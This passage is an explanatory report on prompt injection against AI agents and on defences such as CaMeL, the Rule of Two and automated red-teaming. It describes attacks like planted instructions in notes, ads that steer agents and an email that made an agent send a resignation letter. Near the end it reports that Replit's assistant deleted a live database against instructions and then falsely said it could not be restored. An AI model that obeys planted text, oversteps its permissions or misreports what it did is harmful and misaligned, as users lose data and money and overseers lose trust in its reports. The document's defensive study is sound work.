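Other checks examine what the agent is about to do. An output classifier compares a proposed tool call or answer with the user's request and blocks anything that doesn't fit. MELON checks tool calls without a trained classifier by running the agent again with the user's request hidden. It blocks any call the agent proposes in both runs, since that call probably came from the outside text. MELON reduced attack success to 3.9%, but usefulness on ordinary tasks fell by about seven points and tasks took 2.0 to 3.5 times as long. It can also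 block legitimate calls that depend on the outside text.

An output check is weakest when the harmful action looks like the one the user requested. For example, a payment to a false account number on an invoice has the same form as a genuine payment. Output filters can also have ordinary gaps, as EchoLeak showed. But combining input and output checks can help a great deal, as it did in Anthropic's browser tests.

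### More attacks, weaker training

Developers increasingly use automated attackers to produce training examples. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a large system that does this for both prompt injection and jailbreaks. In November 2026, He and colleagues used two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, to test whether an attacker that finds more successful attacks produces a safer model.

Each tool attacked Qwen3-4B on the same 560 cases. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each tool's collection of attacks, rewarding it for completing the user's task without carrying out the planted task. They tested both copies on 40 cases from a different benchmark, using three attacks absent from training. Two of these attacks had up to about 250 attempts per case, and the third had one. The last row gives the highest success rate among the three.

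| | RL-Hammer | PISmith |
|---|---|---|
| Cases broken while collecting attacks | 33.4% | 68.8% |
| Successful attacks collected | 4,282 | 7,132 |
| Highest attack success after training | 27.5% | 47.5% |

So PISmith's larger collection produced the agent that was easier to hijack. He and colleagues attribute this partly to near-duplicates. An automated attacker rewarded for every success gains little by looking for a second trick once it has found a good one. For example, it might keep telling agents that the user's task is already finished. Both tools encourage variety, but they measure it by wording, so an attack can count as new when only its capital letters have changed or irrelevant text has been added.

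A model that already resists a trick gains almost nothing from training on near-duplicates of it, and they can crowd out other attacks. Suppose a collection has 900 versions of one trick and ten examples of each of ten others, so each rarer trick makes up 1% of the training examples. Adding 4,000 more versions of the common trick makes the collection five times as large and cuts each rarer trick's share to 0.2%. If the number of training steps stays the same, the model gets much less practice against the rarer tricks.

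To look for repetition, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each attack redirected the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. They reduced the descriptions to a small set of recurring strategies and had another model grade, from 0 to 1, how well the set explained unfamiliar attacks. For Qwen3-4B, the score for RL-Hammer's set levelled off near 0.20, and the score for PISmith's stopped improving early in the run. The researchers' own attacker, PIPETTE-Red, receives an extra reward of 1 minus this score for each successful attack, so it gets little extra reward for repeating a known strategy. Its set of strategies reached a score of about 0.60.

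PIPETTE-Red also collected the most attacks, 8,299, and training on them reduced the highest success rate to 20.0%. This is good evidence that a large collection isn't harmful in itself, but it doesn't prove that variety caused the improvement, because the collections also differed in size and sampling. He and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and also acknowledge that nobody has checked the grading model against human judgement.

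The evidence that more attacks can make training worse is weaker than the main comparison suggests. The rates of 47.5% and 27.5% are 19 and 11 cases out of 40, and a gap that large could arise by chance about one time in ten. When the researchers added another model and another training method, PISmith's collection did worse in three of the four settings, but outside the main comparison the differences were only one or two cases. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, also notes that the researchers chose the 40 cases because simple attacks had already worked on them. The comparison is between two trained agents, so it doesn't show that either was worse than an untrained one. The safer conclusion is that the number of successful attacks in a training set is a poor measure of the protection it provides.

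He and colleagues also tried to keep the agent useful. Their full method trains it to check whether each action serves the user's request. It also favours tokens that would be more likely if the agent were told to ignore the planted instruction than if it were told to follow it. After training, Qwen3-4B completed 64.9% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than before. On three other models, revised attacks succeeded in at most 10% of the 40 cases within about 250 attempts. The attacking model was small, so a stronger one may succeed more often.

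### A proof or a measured improvement

A proof covers every attack within a stated limit, while a measured improvement covers only the attacks that were tested. The RobustBench leaderboard includes a 2020 model with a proof that no change of up to 8/255 can affect its correct answers on 32.24% of the test images. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 32.64%, so a better attack could lower that figure by at most 0.4 points. But the model classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. The best entry scores 73.71% under attack but has no proof, so a new attack could lower its score by any amount.

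The best entry is the better classifier for most purposes, even for a cautious buyer, unless new attacks would more than halve its score. The proof is more useful when a company can limit an attacker to the changes the proof covers. A company that scans invoices can rarely do this, because a forger can change whole digits as easily as the shading of the paper.

Agents that read text have no useful equivalent of ε. Adding the word "not" can reverse an instruction, while rewriting a whole email may leave its meaning the same. A proof that covers only small changes in wording would therefore miss most planted instructions. Training and classifiers can reduce the success of a much broader range of attacks, but the reduction has to be measured again when attackers change their methods.

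The value of such a reduction depends on what the attacker stands to gain. In *SecPO*, training cut attack success on one model by about a factor of ten. The attacks that still worked needed 227 queries on average instead of 109, and their average cost rose from $5.92 to $34.90. The higher cost could make it unprofitable to attack thousands of agents to gain a few dollars from each, but it would hardly deter someone seeking a $5,000 payment.

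## Limiting what a hijacked system can do

Training and filters make attacks on an agent less likely to succeed, but some still get through. A company can also restrict what the agent can do, so that a deceived model can't cause serious harm. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger an action with harmful side effects.

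The simplest limit is least privilege, which means giving a system only the access its present task needs. An invoice agent that prepares payments for a clerk to release doesn't need the function that releases them. If a planted instruction hijacks this agent, the attacker can add a false payment to the clerk's queue but can't release it. Ordinary software withholds the release function, so the protection doesn't depend on how persuasive the attacker's text is.

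### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", also proposed a well-known rule for spotting dangerous agents. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining three capabilities:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could be used to steal data

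An agent with all three capabilities can read an attacker's instruction, collect secrets and send them out, as Copilot did in EchoLeak. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft. Willison notes that vendors usually fixed such flaws by blocking the channel used to send data out. That keeps the data from leaking, but the model may still follow the planted instruction, so an agent that can delete emails might delete the wrong ones.

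Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) adapts the trifecta. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change state or communicate externally

Changing state means altering something outside the model, such as a file or a bank balance, so Meta's rule covers integrity as well as theft. Suppose an agent reads invoices and can edit the company's supplier records, but can't send anything outside the company. It lacks the trifecta's third capability because it can't send stolen data out. A planted instruction could still replace a supplier's account number, and the next payment to that supplier would go to the attacker. The Rule of Two flags this agent because it has all three properties.

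When a task needs all three, Meta requires a person's approval or another reliable check. Its example is a travel assistant that searches the web, has the user's private details and asks for confirmation before it books or pays.

In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison, posting as simonw (2025), objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of A and C as "safe". An agent that reads customers' comments and updates a public price list holds no secrets, but a planted comment could make it set a price to zero. He is right that the combination can be dangerous. The price list could itself count as a sensitive system, which would give the agent property B too, but then the rule depends on how broadly a company defines "sensitive". Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege and does not claim that it is sufficient.

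Meta treats a session as new when the model starts with a fresh prompt, but an agent with memory could save a planted instruction today and read it tomorrow in a session that has access to sensitive systems or private data (B) and can change state or communicate externally (C). The saved notes would therefore have to count as untrustworthy input.

### Designs that limit the effect of outside text

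An invoice agent often needs all three properties. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs that let an agent keep useful powers by limiting how outside text can affect them:

| Design | Restriction | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing, if it arrives in the results |
| Plan then execute | The model chooses its tool calls before it reads outside data | Change the details of those calls |
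| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and returns a limited answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another without tools reads outside data | Falsify what the reading model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a complete program before any model reads outside data | Falsify the values that the program handles |
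| Context minimisation | The program removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the choice of action, if it was in the request |

Suppose a user asks an agent to find this month's invoices among many files and email them to the accounts department. Instructions in a hostile file could make an ordinary agent send other documents to the attacker. With map-reduce, the copy of the model that reads the hostile file can answer only yes or no. At worst, the file is wrongly counted as an invoice, which the attacker could also achieve by sending a false invoice.

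The tradeoff is that no agent built with these designs can do arbitrary tasks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to be able to offer reliable guarantees.

### How CaMeL handles one request

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, combines a program written in advance with a record of where each piece of data came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes it and reproduces an example from DeepMind's paper. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. A simplified plan might look like this:

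```
notes    = find_notes("last meeting")
address  = read(notes, "Bob's email address")
name     = read(notes, "the document Bob asked for")
document = fetch(name)
send_email(address, document)
```

CaMeL would handle the request as follows:

1. A planning model receives the user's request and writes the program. It never sees the notes, so nothing in them can add a step.
2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program line by line, fetches the notes and labels their contents with their source.
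3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the notes and extracts the address and the document's name. The interpreter can insist on the right type of answer, such as an email address, and doesn't show the answer to the planning model.
4. The interpreter passes the labels on. Because the address came from the notes, it is as untrusted as they are. The document's label can also state who may read it.
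5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks a policy. For example, the policy might allow any recipient on the user's list of trusted contacts and ask the user about anyone else.

Suppose an attacker has replaced Bob's address in the notes. The program runs as planned, but the reading model returns the attacker's address. Willison's earlier design, the dual LLM in the table, would send the document because it separates the two models but has no labels or policy. CaMeL stops at step 5 because the address came from the notes and is not a trusted contact.

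The attacker could change the document's name instead. Bob's address would then pass the check, so the policy must also check that Bob is allowed to read whatever the program fetched. If Bob is allowed to read both the right document and the wrong one, CaMeL will still send the wrong one.

CaMeL's two protections therefore differ in strength. If the interpreter works correctly, no wording in the notes can add a tool call to the plan, so this protection doesn't depend on a list of known attacks. The protection for the details in each call is weaker because it depends on how good the written policy is.

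### Security and completed tasks on AgentDojo

CaMeL's designers claimed that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo, the set of agent tasks used in many of the tests above. Later tests support the claim about security but show a large loss of usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran CaMeL's published code with some adaptations, and none of 629 attacks succeeded. But CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw, the paper's own system. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), which also presents a competing defence, used a different set of tasks and found that CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks but scored 31.0% for usefulness.

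Both comparisons come from competitors, and the results depend heavily on the setup. CaMeL's planning model needs the format of a tool's output before the tool returns anything, and AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions omit it. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues had to add the formats to get reasonable results in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), as CaMeL's designers had done. A low completion rate may therefore partly reflect poor tool documentation.

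Better documentation won't help with tasks that nobody can plan in advance. If a user asks an agent to read a supplier's letter and deal with whatever it raises, the right steps depend on the letter. *Agent-Sentry* reports that CaMeL completed no tasks for three agents from the AgentDyn benchmark. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) cites the same result for the whole benchmark. The latter paper proposes a system that can plan again as results arrive, and reports that this recovers almost all of the lost usefulness.

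### When one agent instructs another

A company may divide work among several agents, with one giving instructions to the others. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested whether CaMeL still protects such a system if every agent uses it. They asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a Slack message summarizing job applicants. One agent fetched the applicants' details from a database in which the researchers had planted an instruction. The coordinating agent then passed the summary to a third agent that sends messages.

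The plans of the first two agents didn't change, but the third agent received the summary in an instruction from the coordinating agent, which it treats as its user. Its planning model therefore handled the planted text as a trusted request, even though the text came from untrusted data, and added a step to email an outside address.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately, and the interpreter refuses any instruction that contains data from a tool. They compared it with ordinary CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo for several agents, using 949 attacks on each of five models:

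| Protection | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% |

Zero successful attacks on this test is weak evidence by itself, because the attacks were fixed and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them even without CaMeL. The stronger evidence is that every attack that beat ordinary CaMeL had crossed from one agent to another in this way. The experiment used no policies on data, so it tested only the fixed plans.

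On a separate set of professional tasks, ordinary CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Better planning models may therefore reduce the loss. Multi-CaMeL lowered the rate by a further 3.2 points on average. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found that rearranging the agents can recover some usefulness, but only up to a limit if nothing else changes. It calls for better ways to decide when a system may relax its restrictions on particular data.

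### Agents that operate a screen

An agent that uses a mouse and keyboard normally checks the screen before each action, which exposes its planning model to whatever a website displays. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write the whole plan without access to the screen. The plan contains branches for situations that might arise. For example, it might use a second model to check for a cookie notice and close the notice if there is one. These plans averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and 5 calls for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo.

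The researchers report that the restricted system kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a set of tasks in ordinary desktop programs. It completed 62 of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had apparently completed without the restriction. A task counted as completed if any of five attempts worked, so someone would have to pick out the successful attempt. With a single attempt, the system completed 31 tasks, or 28%.

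In what Foerster and colleagues call branch steering, an attacker influences which branch of the plan the agent takes, though the attacker can't add a branch. In their demonstration, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The agent tried to close it, as planned, and landed on the attacker's website. The researchers tried two extra checks, comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and asking another model for a second opinion, but versions of the attack got past both.

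Later designs give the planning model a partial view of the screen. In *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026), the user lists trusted websites and email contacts, and the planning model receives only the trusted parts of the screen. *Secure-CUA* (2026) also hides untrusted parts, but an isolated model can examine a hidden part and return a single value of a fixed type. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) restricts both the plan and the data in each action. It leaves open how to check the meaning of free text, and a list of trusted sites can't check that either.

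### Narrow permissions and sandboxes

An agent's login usually allows far more than its task requires. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may open a system without establishing which actions the agent is authorized to take. The company could let the invoice agent pay only accounts already in the supplier record, and never more than the purchase order allows. A hijacked agent could still pay a real supplier too early, but it couldn't send money to a new account.

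Narrow permissions also block some legitimate work. *Bounded Agents* (2026) measured a loss of 8.6 percentage points in usefulness on AgentDojo with Claude Sonnet 4.6, even with simulated human approval for some actions that its rules would otherwise have blocked.

The rules must also be correct. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) audited the policies for 24 points where an agent's output takes effect, covering 149 fields, and initially found 18 faults, nine of them high-severity. Some policies failed to restrict where data could go, and others accepted approval in ordinary language, which planted text might imitate. Permissions that look harmless can also be dangerous together. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that is only allowed to search for files and move them, which is enough to put a confidential file in a public folder.

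A sandbox makes a system only slightly less useful when the task needs nothing outside it. Meta's example is a research assistant whose browser runs in a sandbox without any of the user's signed-in accounts. A planted instruction could send this assistant to the wrong website, but the assistant couldn't use the user's email or bank account from the sandbox. The invoice agent benefits less from a sandbox because it has to make payments outside it.

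### Human approval

Meta's rule and CaMeL both refer some decisions to a person. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect a vigilant user of an email assistant to catch many attacks, such as one that sends a message to the wrong recipient. Reviewing drafts is fairly easy on a desktop computer but much harder through a voice assistant. Even a careful reader could miss data hidden in invisible characters, and few people can judge whether an unfamiliar computer command is safe.

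Constant requests for approval may also wear people down. CaMeL's designers acknowledge this problem, and Willison fears that users will end up saying yes to everything. He mentions the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing email while tired from jet lag. Meta lists a user blindly confirming a warning among the ways its rule can fail. The three sources offer plausible arguments and one anecdote, but none measured how often people approve requests without reading them.

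Tests of usefulness don't settle the question either. *Bounded Agents* simulated its approvals, and *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* assumed that the user approved every disclosure. If real users also approved every disclosure, they would complete as many tasks as the tests suggest, but their approval wouldn't stop any attacks.

Some products now ask users to approve actions less often. Willison notes that in 2026 Anthropic made its auto mode safeguards the default for most paid plans of its coding agent, Claude Code. This spares users many decisions but relies on filters that an attacker may be able to evade.

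Approval probably works best when requests are rare and informative. If the invoice agent handles 200 invoices a day and asks about every payment, almost every request the clerk sees will be genuine. If it asks only when an account number is new, it might ask two or three times a day, and the clerk will have time to check each request. Dziemian and colleagues found that a hijacked agent can hide what it is doing, so the surrounding software should write the request. With CaMeL's labels, the software could show the clerk that the account number came from an email that arrived that morning.

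### False information that a person acts on

All of these designs restrict actions, but none can verify that a permitted message is true. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant with a fixed plan to read today's calendar and email the schedule to the user's boss. An attacker who plants a calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient, but can still alter the body of the email.

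*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a mild case from *AgentDojo* tests of another restricted agent. A user asked the agent to book one hotel, and planted text in that hotel's reviews recommended another. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews to the user, including the planted recommendation. The benchmark counted this as a successful attack. The paper attributes this to a flaw in the benchmark's text matching, since the policy allowed public reviews to reach the user. That is fair here because the user had already chosen a hotel, but the same recommendation could have misled a user who wanted advice on where to stay.

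The danger is greater when a payment depends on the message. Suppose the company removes the payment function and lets the invoice agent only summarise emails for the clerk. A forged email claims that a supplier has changed banks. The agent includes the new account number in its summary, and the clerk pays it. The agent called no forbidden tool, and the clerk had the authority to pay, but the email induced both to make a mistake. Meta classes misinformation in an agent's response as a lower-consequence outcome, which understates the risk when people use the response to make payments.

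Labels could warn the clerk that the account number came from an email and differs from the supplier record. But an honest supplier's email about a real change of bank would carry the same label, so the clerk has to check the change some other way, such as by calling the supplier on a phone number the company already had.

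## Which weaknesses can be repaired for good

NVIDIA fixed the flaws in Triton by releasing a new version. Training has made attacks on learned behaviour rarer, but no developer has released a general-purpose model that rules them out. Comiter argued in 2019 that this difference is fundamental, because ordinary cyberattacks exploit mistakes in code, while attacks on AI exploit limits of the algorithms themselves, which a patch can't remove. He gave three reasons: models learn brittle patterns, they depend entirely on their data, and nobody can inspect a neural network well enough to tell an attack from ordinary poor performance.

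Comiter wrote that the weaknesses "currently" cannot be fixed and called them a fact of mathematical life "at least for the foreseeable future". He allowed that researchers might one day find a technical solution to some of them. His claim was therefore a judgement about the methods of 2019, and he offered no proof that better methods are impossible.

### Official statements on prompt injection

Later statements mostly concern prompt injection and are similarly hedged. In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which called it "very possible" that developers will never fully prevent these attacks. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), about the company's browser with a built-in agent, described prompt injection as "unlikely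 to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to online scams. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that outside experts called the risks "a feature not a bug".

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that ranks software risks, published a report on AI agents in June 2026. OWASP links prompt injection to six of its ten categories of risk for agents. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* summarises the report and attributes the problem to the architecture of models, which receive commands and outside text as one stream of tokens. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP, in a separate list that August, advised designers to assume that attackers will eventually get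 past the model's instruction boundary.

These statements agree, but they are not independent evidence, because they rest largely on the same observation about how models process text. They also don't show that attacks are common. OWASP acknowledges that prompt injection would not make its August top ten on incident counts alone. It attributes the low count to companies' defensive efforts, but the count would also be low if few criminals were trying.

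### How programmers repaired SQL injection

SQL injection shows what a complete repair looks like. Suppose a program needs to look up a supplier's account number. With a parameterised query, it first sends the database a command with a gap in it:

```
SELECT account FROM suppliers WHERE name = ?
```

1. The database reads this command and works out what to do: find one supplier and return the account number.
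2. The program then sends the supplier's name separately.
3. The database compares the name with the names in its records. If an attacker has typed a database command instead of a name, the database looks for a supplier with that odd name and finds none.

The protection covers every name that anyone could type, without needing a list of known attacks. David C argues that language models have no equivalent of the first step, because they only predict the next token from all the text so far. In his example, a recruitment system asks a model to score job applications, and an applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it. The model may treat that sentence as an instruction.

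According to David C, attacks on databases peaked around 2010, more than a decade after they were first described, and are now rare on websites. He fears a similar wave of break-ins through AI systems, with no complete repair to end it.

The comparison leaves out that the repair works partly because the programmer knows in advance what the database should do with the name, and so can settle the command before the name arrives. Nobody can settle a command in advance for "read this letter and deal with whatever it raises". Part of the difficulty therefore comes from the jobs people give to language models, and would remain if another kind of program did the same jobs.

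### The argument that prompt injection is permanent

The case for a permanent weakness has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Instructions and data reach the model through one channel.
2. The model has no guaranteed way to separate them.
3. An attacker can search through many inputs for one that works.
4. Therefore, no complete repair exists within the model.

The first premise describes how developers build models today, but they could build them differently. For example, each token could carry a mark of its source that only the serving software can set. An attacker could then no longer pass off an email as the user's words by imitating the formatting. But the model's weights would still determine what effect the email had.

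Separation can be reliable without being guaranteed, which is a good reply to the second premise. A model that predicts the next token can still take account of who wrote the earlier ones, and training can strengthen this, as the low attack success rates for Claude Opus 5 suggest. A processor also just carries out one instruction after another, yet a database running on it can keep commands and data apart because it follows explicit rules that a programmer can check. Nobody can yet check a large model's weights in the same way, so the premise is true, but it doesn't imply that the separation is poor or will always be impossible to verify.

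Even if an agent knew the source of all the text it read, it would still face the harder problem of judging which instructions the user would accept, and no mark on the tokens can settle that. For example, a user may ask an agent to install a program by following the steps in its manual. The manual is outside text, and the user wants the agent to obey it, but not if a step says to email the user's passwords to a stranger.

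### The cost of searching for an attack

The third premise ignores the cost of a search. David C recommends logging failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several attempts and the early ones may give them away. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the company detects and blocks the attacker after a failed attempt with probability d. If the attacker keeps trying until one of these happens, the chance of success is:

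p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.2% and each failed attempt is detected with probability d = 5%, the attacker has a 3.9% chance of succeeding before being detected. Without any detection, the attacker would eventually succeed. Monitoring can therefore make a large difference even if it misses 95% of failed attempts.

However, an attacker can practise on their own copy of a product, where the company sees nothing, or on a different model. If practice raises p to 50%, the chance of success is 95% with the same monitoring. Attacks carried over between models in the Arena competition, and agent swarms did better with more queries, which shows that practice can help.

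OpenAI tries to find attacks before criminals do. It used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the Atlas agent. The attacking model sends a planted instruction to a simulator, which runs the agent and returns a full record of its reasoning and actions. The attacking model then revises the instruction and tries again. In one attack, an email in the user's inbox contained an instruction to send the user's resignation letter to the chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the resignation letter instead.

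OpenAI trains new versions of the agent against such attacks. Unlike outsiders, it can read the agent's private reasoning, and it can use far more computing power than most attackers. OpenAI's account shows that a search can find new attacks, including some that human testers had missed, but it gives no success rates and doesn't show how many attacks remain.

The three premises show that nobody has a complete repair within the model or knows how to verify one, but they don't prove that such a repair is impossible. The conclusion also applies only to the model. A system such as CaMeL can stop planted text from adding a tool call even if the text completely deceives the model that reads it.

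David C also prioritizes safeguards outside the model. He endorses a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. While reading an invoice, the invoice agent could then only submit a bill for approval, because that is all the supplier may do. The rule wouldn't help the recruiter much, because a hidden sentence can raise an applicant's score even if the model has no tools and, like the applicant, no privileges.

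### The argument that altered inputs will always work

Comiter similarly argues that attackers who use adversarial examples have an inherent advantage, because the training data is finite and the number of ways to alter an input is infinite. But a finite rule can cover infinitely many inputs. For example, a certificate from randomized smoothing covers every change within its radius. Whether an attacker has the advantage depends on what the model learned from its examples, and the number of examples doesn't determine that.

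Comiter's better argument is that models learn brittle patterns. Researchers disagree about why, and some of the proposed causes look easier to remove than others. If a network learns fragile features because its training rewards only accuracy, different training can make it rely on them less. Adversarial training has done this, with large gains on RobustBench. The weakness is therefore a matter of degree, though further progress looks likely to take a lot of resources.

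Researchers already have guarantees for small changes to images, but a complete repair would need a precise description of every change that leaves an image's meaning intact, and nobody has one. This obstacle also differs from the one in prompt injection.

### What the impossibility results prove

Some researchers have tried to prove that certain repairs can't work. The NIST classification by Vassilev and colleagues (2025) cites impossibility results that limit common defences. NIST adds that the widely used learning algorithms have no information-theoretic security proofs, which would hold even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. It overstates the contrast with modern cryptography, because most everyday encryption has no such proof either and relies on calculations that nobody knows how to do quickly.

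A theorem by Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial Vulnerability for Any Classifier*, illustrates what a result of this kind assumes. It treats each image as the output g(z) of a smooth function g. Here z is a list of d random numbers from a standard normal distribution, and moving z by a distance t changes the image by at most L × t. In the simplest case, a classifier sorts the images into two equally common classes, "genuine" and "forged":

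1. The values of z that lead to "genuine" have a total probability of one half.
2. By a known property of the normal distribution, the points within a distance t of any such set have a total probability of at least Φ(t). (Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below t.)
3. The "forged" points farther than t from every "genuine" point therefore have a probability of at most 1 − Φ(t). The same limit applies with the classes reversed.
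4. A move of at most t can therefore change the answer for at least 2Φ(t) − 1 of all images.

For t = 2, that is 95% of images. If d is 10,000, two random values of z are typically about 141 apart, so a move of 2 is tiny by comparison. The result applies to every classifier, whatever its design or training.

The theorem doesn't show that every classifier makes mistakes. Some of these moves turn a genuine invoice into a forged one, so the classifier's answer should change. The theorem also guarantees only that the image changes by at most 2L, and L may be large. If real images of the two classes look very different, g must stretch distances a lot to keep them apart. The theorem then allows a classifier that resists all small changes.

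*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov et al., 2023) studies filters that judge a language model's output by its meaning. If the model can encode its answer in a way the user specified, a filter without the key can't determine what the answer means. And if the output can be any computer program, no filter can correctly decide in every case whether the program does something forbidden.

A cautious filter can still block whatever it can't read or analyse, though it will also block some harmless output. Encoding also helps a user attempting a jailbreak more than it helps a dishonest supplier. Unless the model can get the key elsewhere, a planted email has to contain everything needed to decode it, so a sufficiently capable filter could decode it too. Neither result proves that every agent must be vulnerable to hijacking by planted instructions.

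### Are people evidence that models could do better?

Human eyesight suggests that a system can recognise objects accurately without being brittle. Comiter points out that someone who has never seen a stop sign with graffiti on it would still recognise one. Changes of 8/255, which defeat an ordinary network, rarely affect what a person sees.

Comparing human vision with machine vision favours people in two ways. Nobody has the "weights" of a human brain, so an attacker can't use gradients to find the worst image for a particular person. People also decide what the right answer is. In a 2018 study by Elsayed and colleagues, people who saw images for less than a tenth of a second were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the images had been altered to deceive neural networks. Human eyesight is therefore good evidence that models could become much more robust, but not that they could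 become immune.

Comiter's own historical example shows people making this kind of mistake. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies put inflatable tanks across the Channel from Calais, and German analysts mistook them for real ones in aerial photographs. He argues that a person at the site would have recognized the fakes. That is probably true, but it suggests that people are robust partly because they can look again from somewhere else. A vehicle that combines several views or sensors can do the same without a better image classifier.

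People are a less encouraging example with text. OpenAI hopes users will eventually trust its agent as they would a "highly competent, security-aware colleague". Such a colleague would ignore most fraudulent emails but could still fall for a convincing one.

### New flaws in ordinary code

Software developers haven't eliminated flaws in their code either. Help Net Security reports that the agent projects with the most security advisories are the automation platform n8n with 57, Claude Code with 22, AutoGPT with 15, Dify with 13 and Roo-Code with 11. These counts depend partly on how closely people examine each project and how openly its developers report flaws, so they don't rank the projects by safety, but they do show that flaws keep appearing. Seven of the 53 projects in the survey release a new version at least once a day, and each version can add errors.

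Even a complete repair for one kind of flaw works only where programmers use it. In 2023, long after parameterised queries had become standard, criminals used SQL injection against MOVEit, a file-transfer program, and stole data from more than 2,000 organisations. Some repairs also depend on chance. David C cites ARM's Memory Tagging Extension, which labels blocks of memory so that the processor can stop a program from using the wrong one. It has only 16 labels, so two blocks can share a label by chance.

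The software that contains an agent also has flaws. Cursor, a coding tool, ran some harmless-looking commands without asking the user. CVE-2026-22708 let an attacker alter the environment so that these commands ran the attacker's code. In OpenAI's Codex CLI, CVE-2025-59532 let the agent's output change the limits of its sandbox.

Comiter's contrast therefore holds for individual flaws and for some kinds of flaw, but not for whole programs. A programmer can fix the check that Codex CLI got wrong and show that the fix works for every output, but no developer can yet do the same for a model's tendency to be misled by a persuasive email. Even a company that has installed every patch can't assume its software has no flaws.

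### Evidence for three kinds of protection

A defence can eliminate a weakness, make attacks cost more than they are worth, or limit the damage. Each aim needs different evidence:

| Aim | Example | Evidence that would establish it | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliminate the weakness | Parameterised queries | A proof or enforced rule that covers every input in the threat model, and a check that the running system follows it | One successful attack within the threat model |
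| Make attacks too costly | Training against automated attackers | The cost of the best known attack, measured by skilled outsiders and compared with what an attacker could gain | A cheaper attack, or one that attackers can reuse |
| Contain the damage | A payment function that accepts only known accounts | A limit on the loss that holds whatever the model outputs | A harmful action that the limits allow |

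Encryption also relies on attacks requiring too much computation, but the evidence that they do is stronger. Cryptographers have spent decades looking for faster ways to break the standard methods, and can estimate how much computation the best known attack needs. Estimates for language models are much less stable, as Yin and colleagues showed when their attacker broke models that had resisted every earlier attacker. A developer who claims that attacks require too much computation therefore has to keep measuring how much they need as attackers improve.

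Containment is easier to test because the test doesn't require a good attack. David C advises designers to consider the worst that could happen if an attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. A company can test this by disconnecting the model and letting a tester choose every tool call. If the tester can pay only known suppliers for open purchase orders, a planted instruction can't make the agent send money to a new account, provided the tester looked hard enough for gaps. The result still holds if the company changes the model but not the tools or permissions.

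The same limits protect against errors that no attacker caused. In 2025, a coding assistant from Replit deleted a company's live database despite instructions to change nothing, then falsely claimed that nobody could restore it. Without permission to delete the database, the assistant could not have deleted it.

For some tasks, the worst permitted outcome is still too harmful. The recruiter can take away all the model's tools and still reject a better candidate because of a sentence hidden in someone else's CV. David C advises that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.
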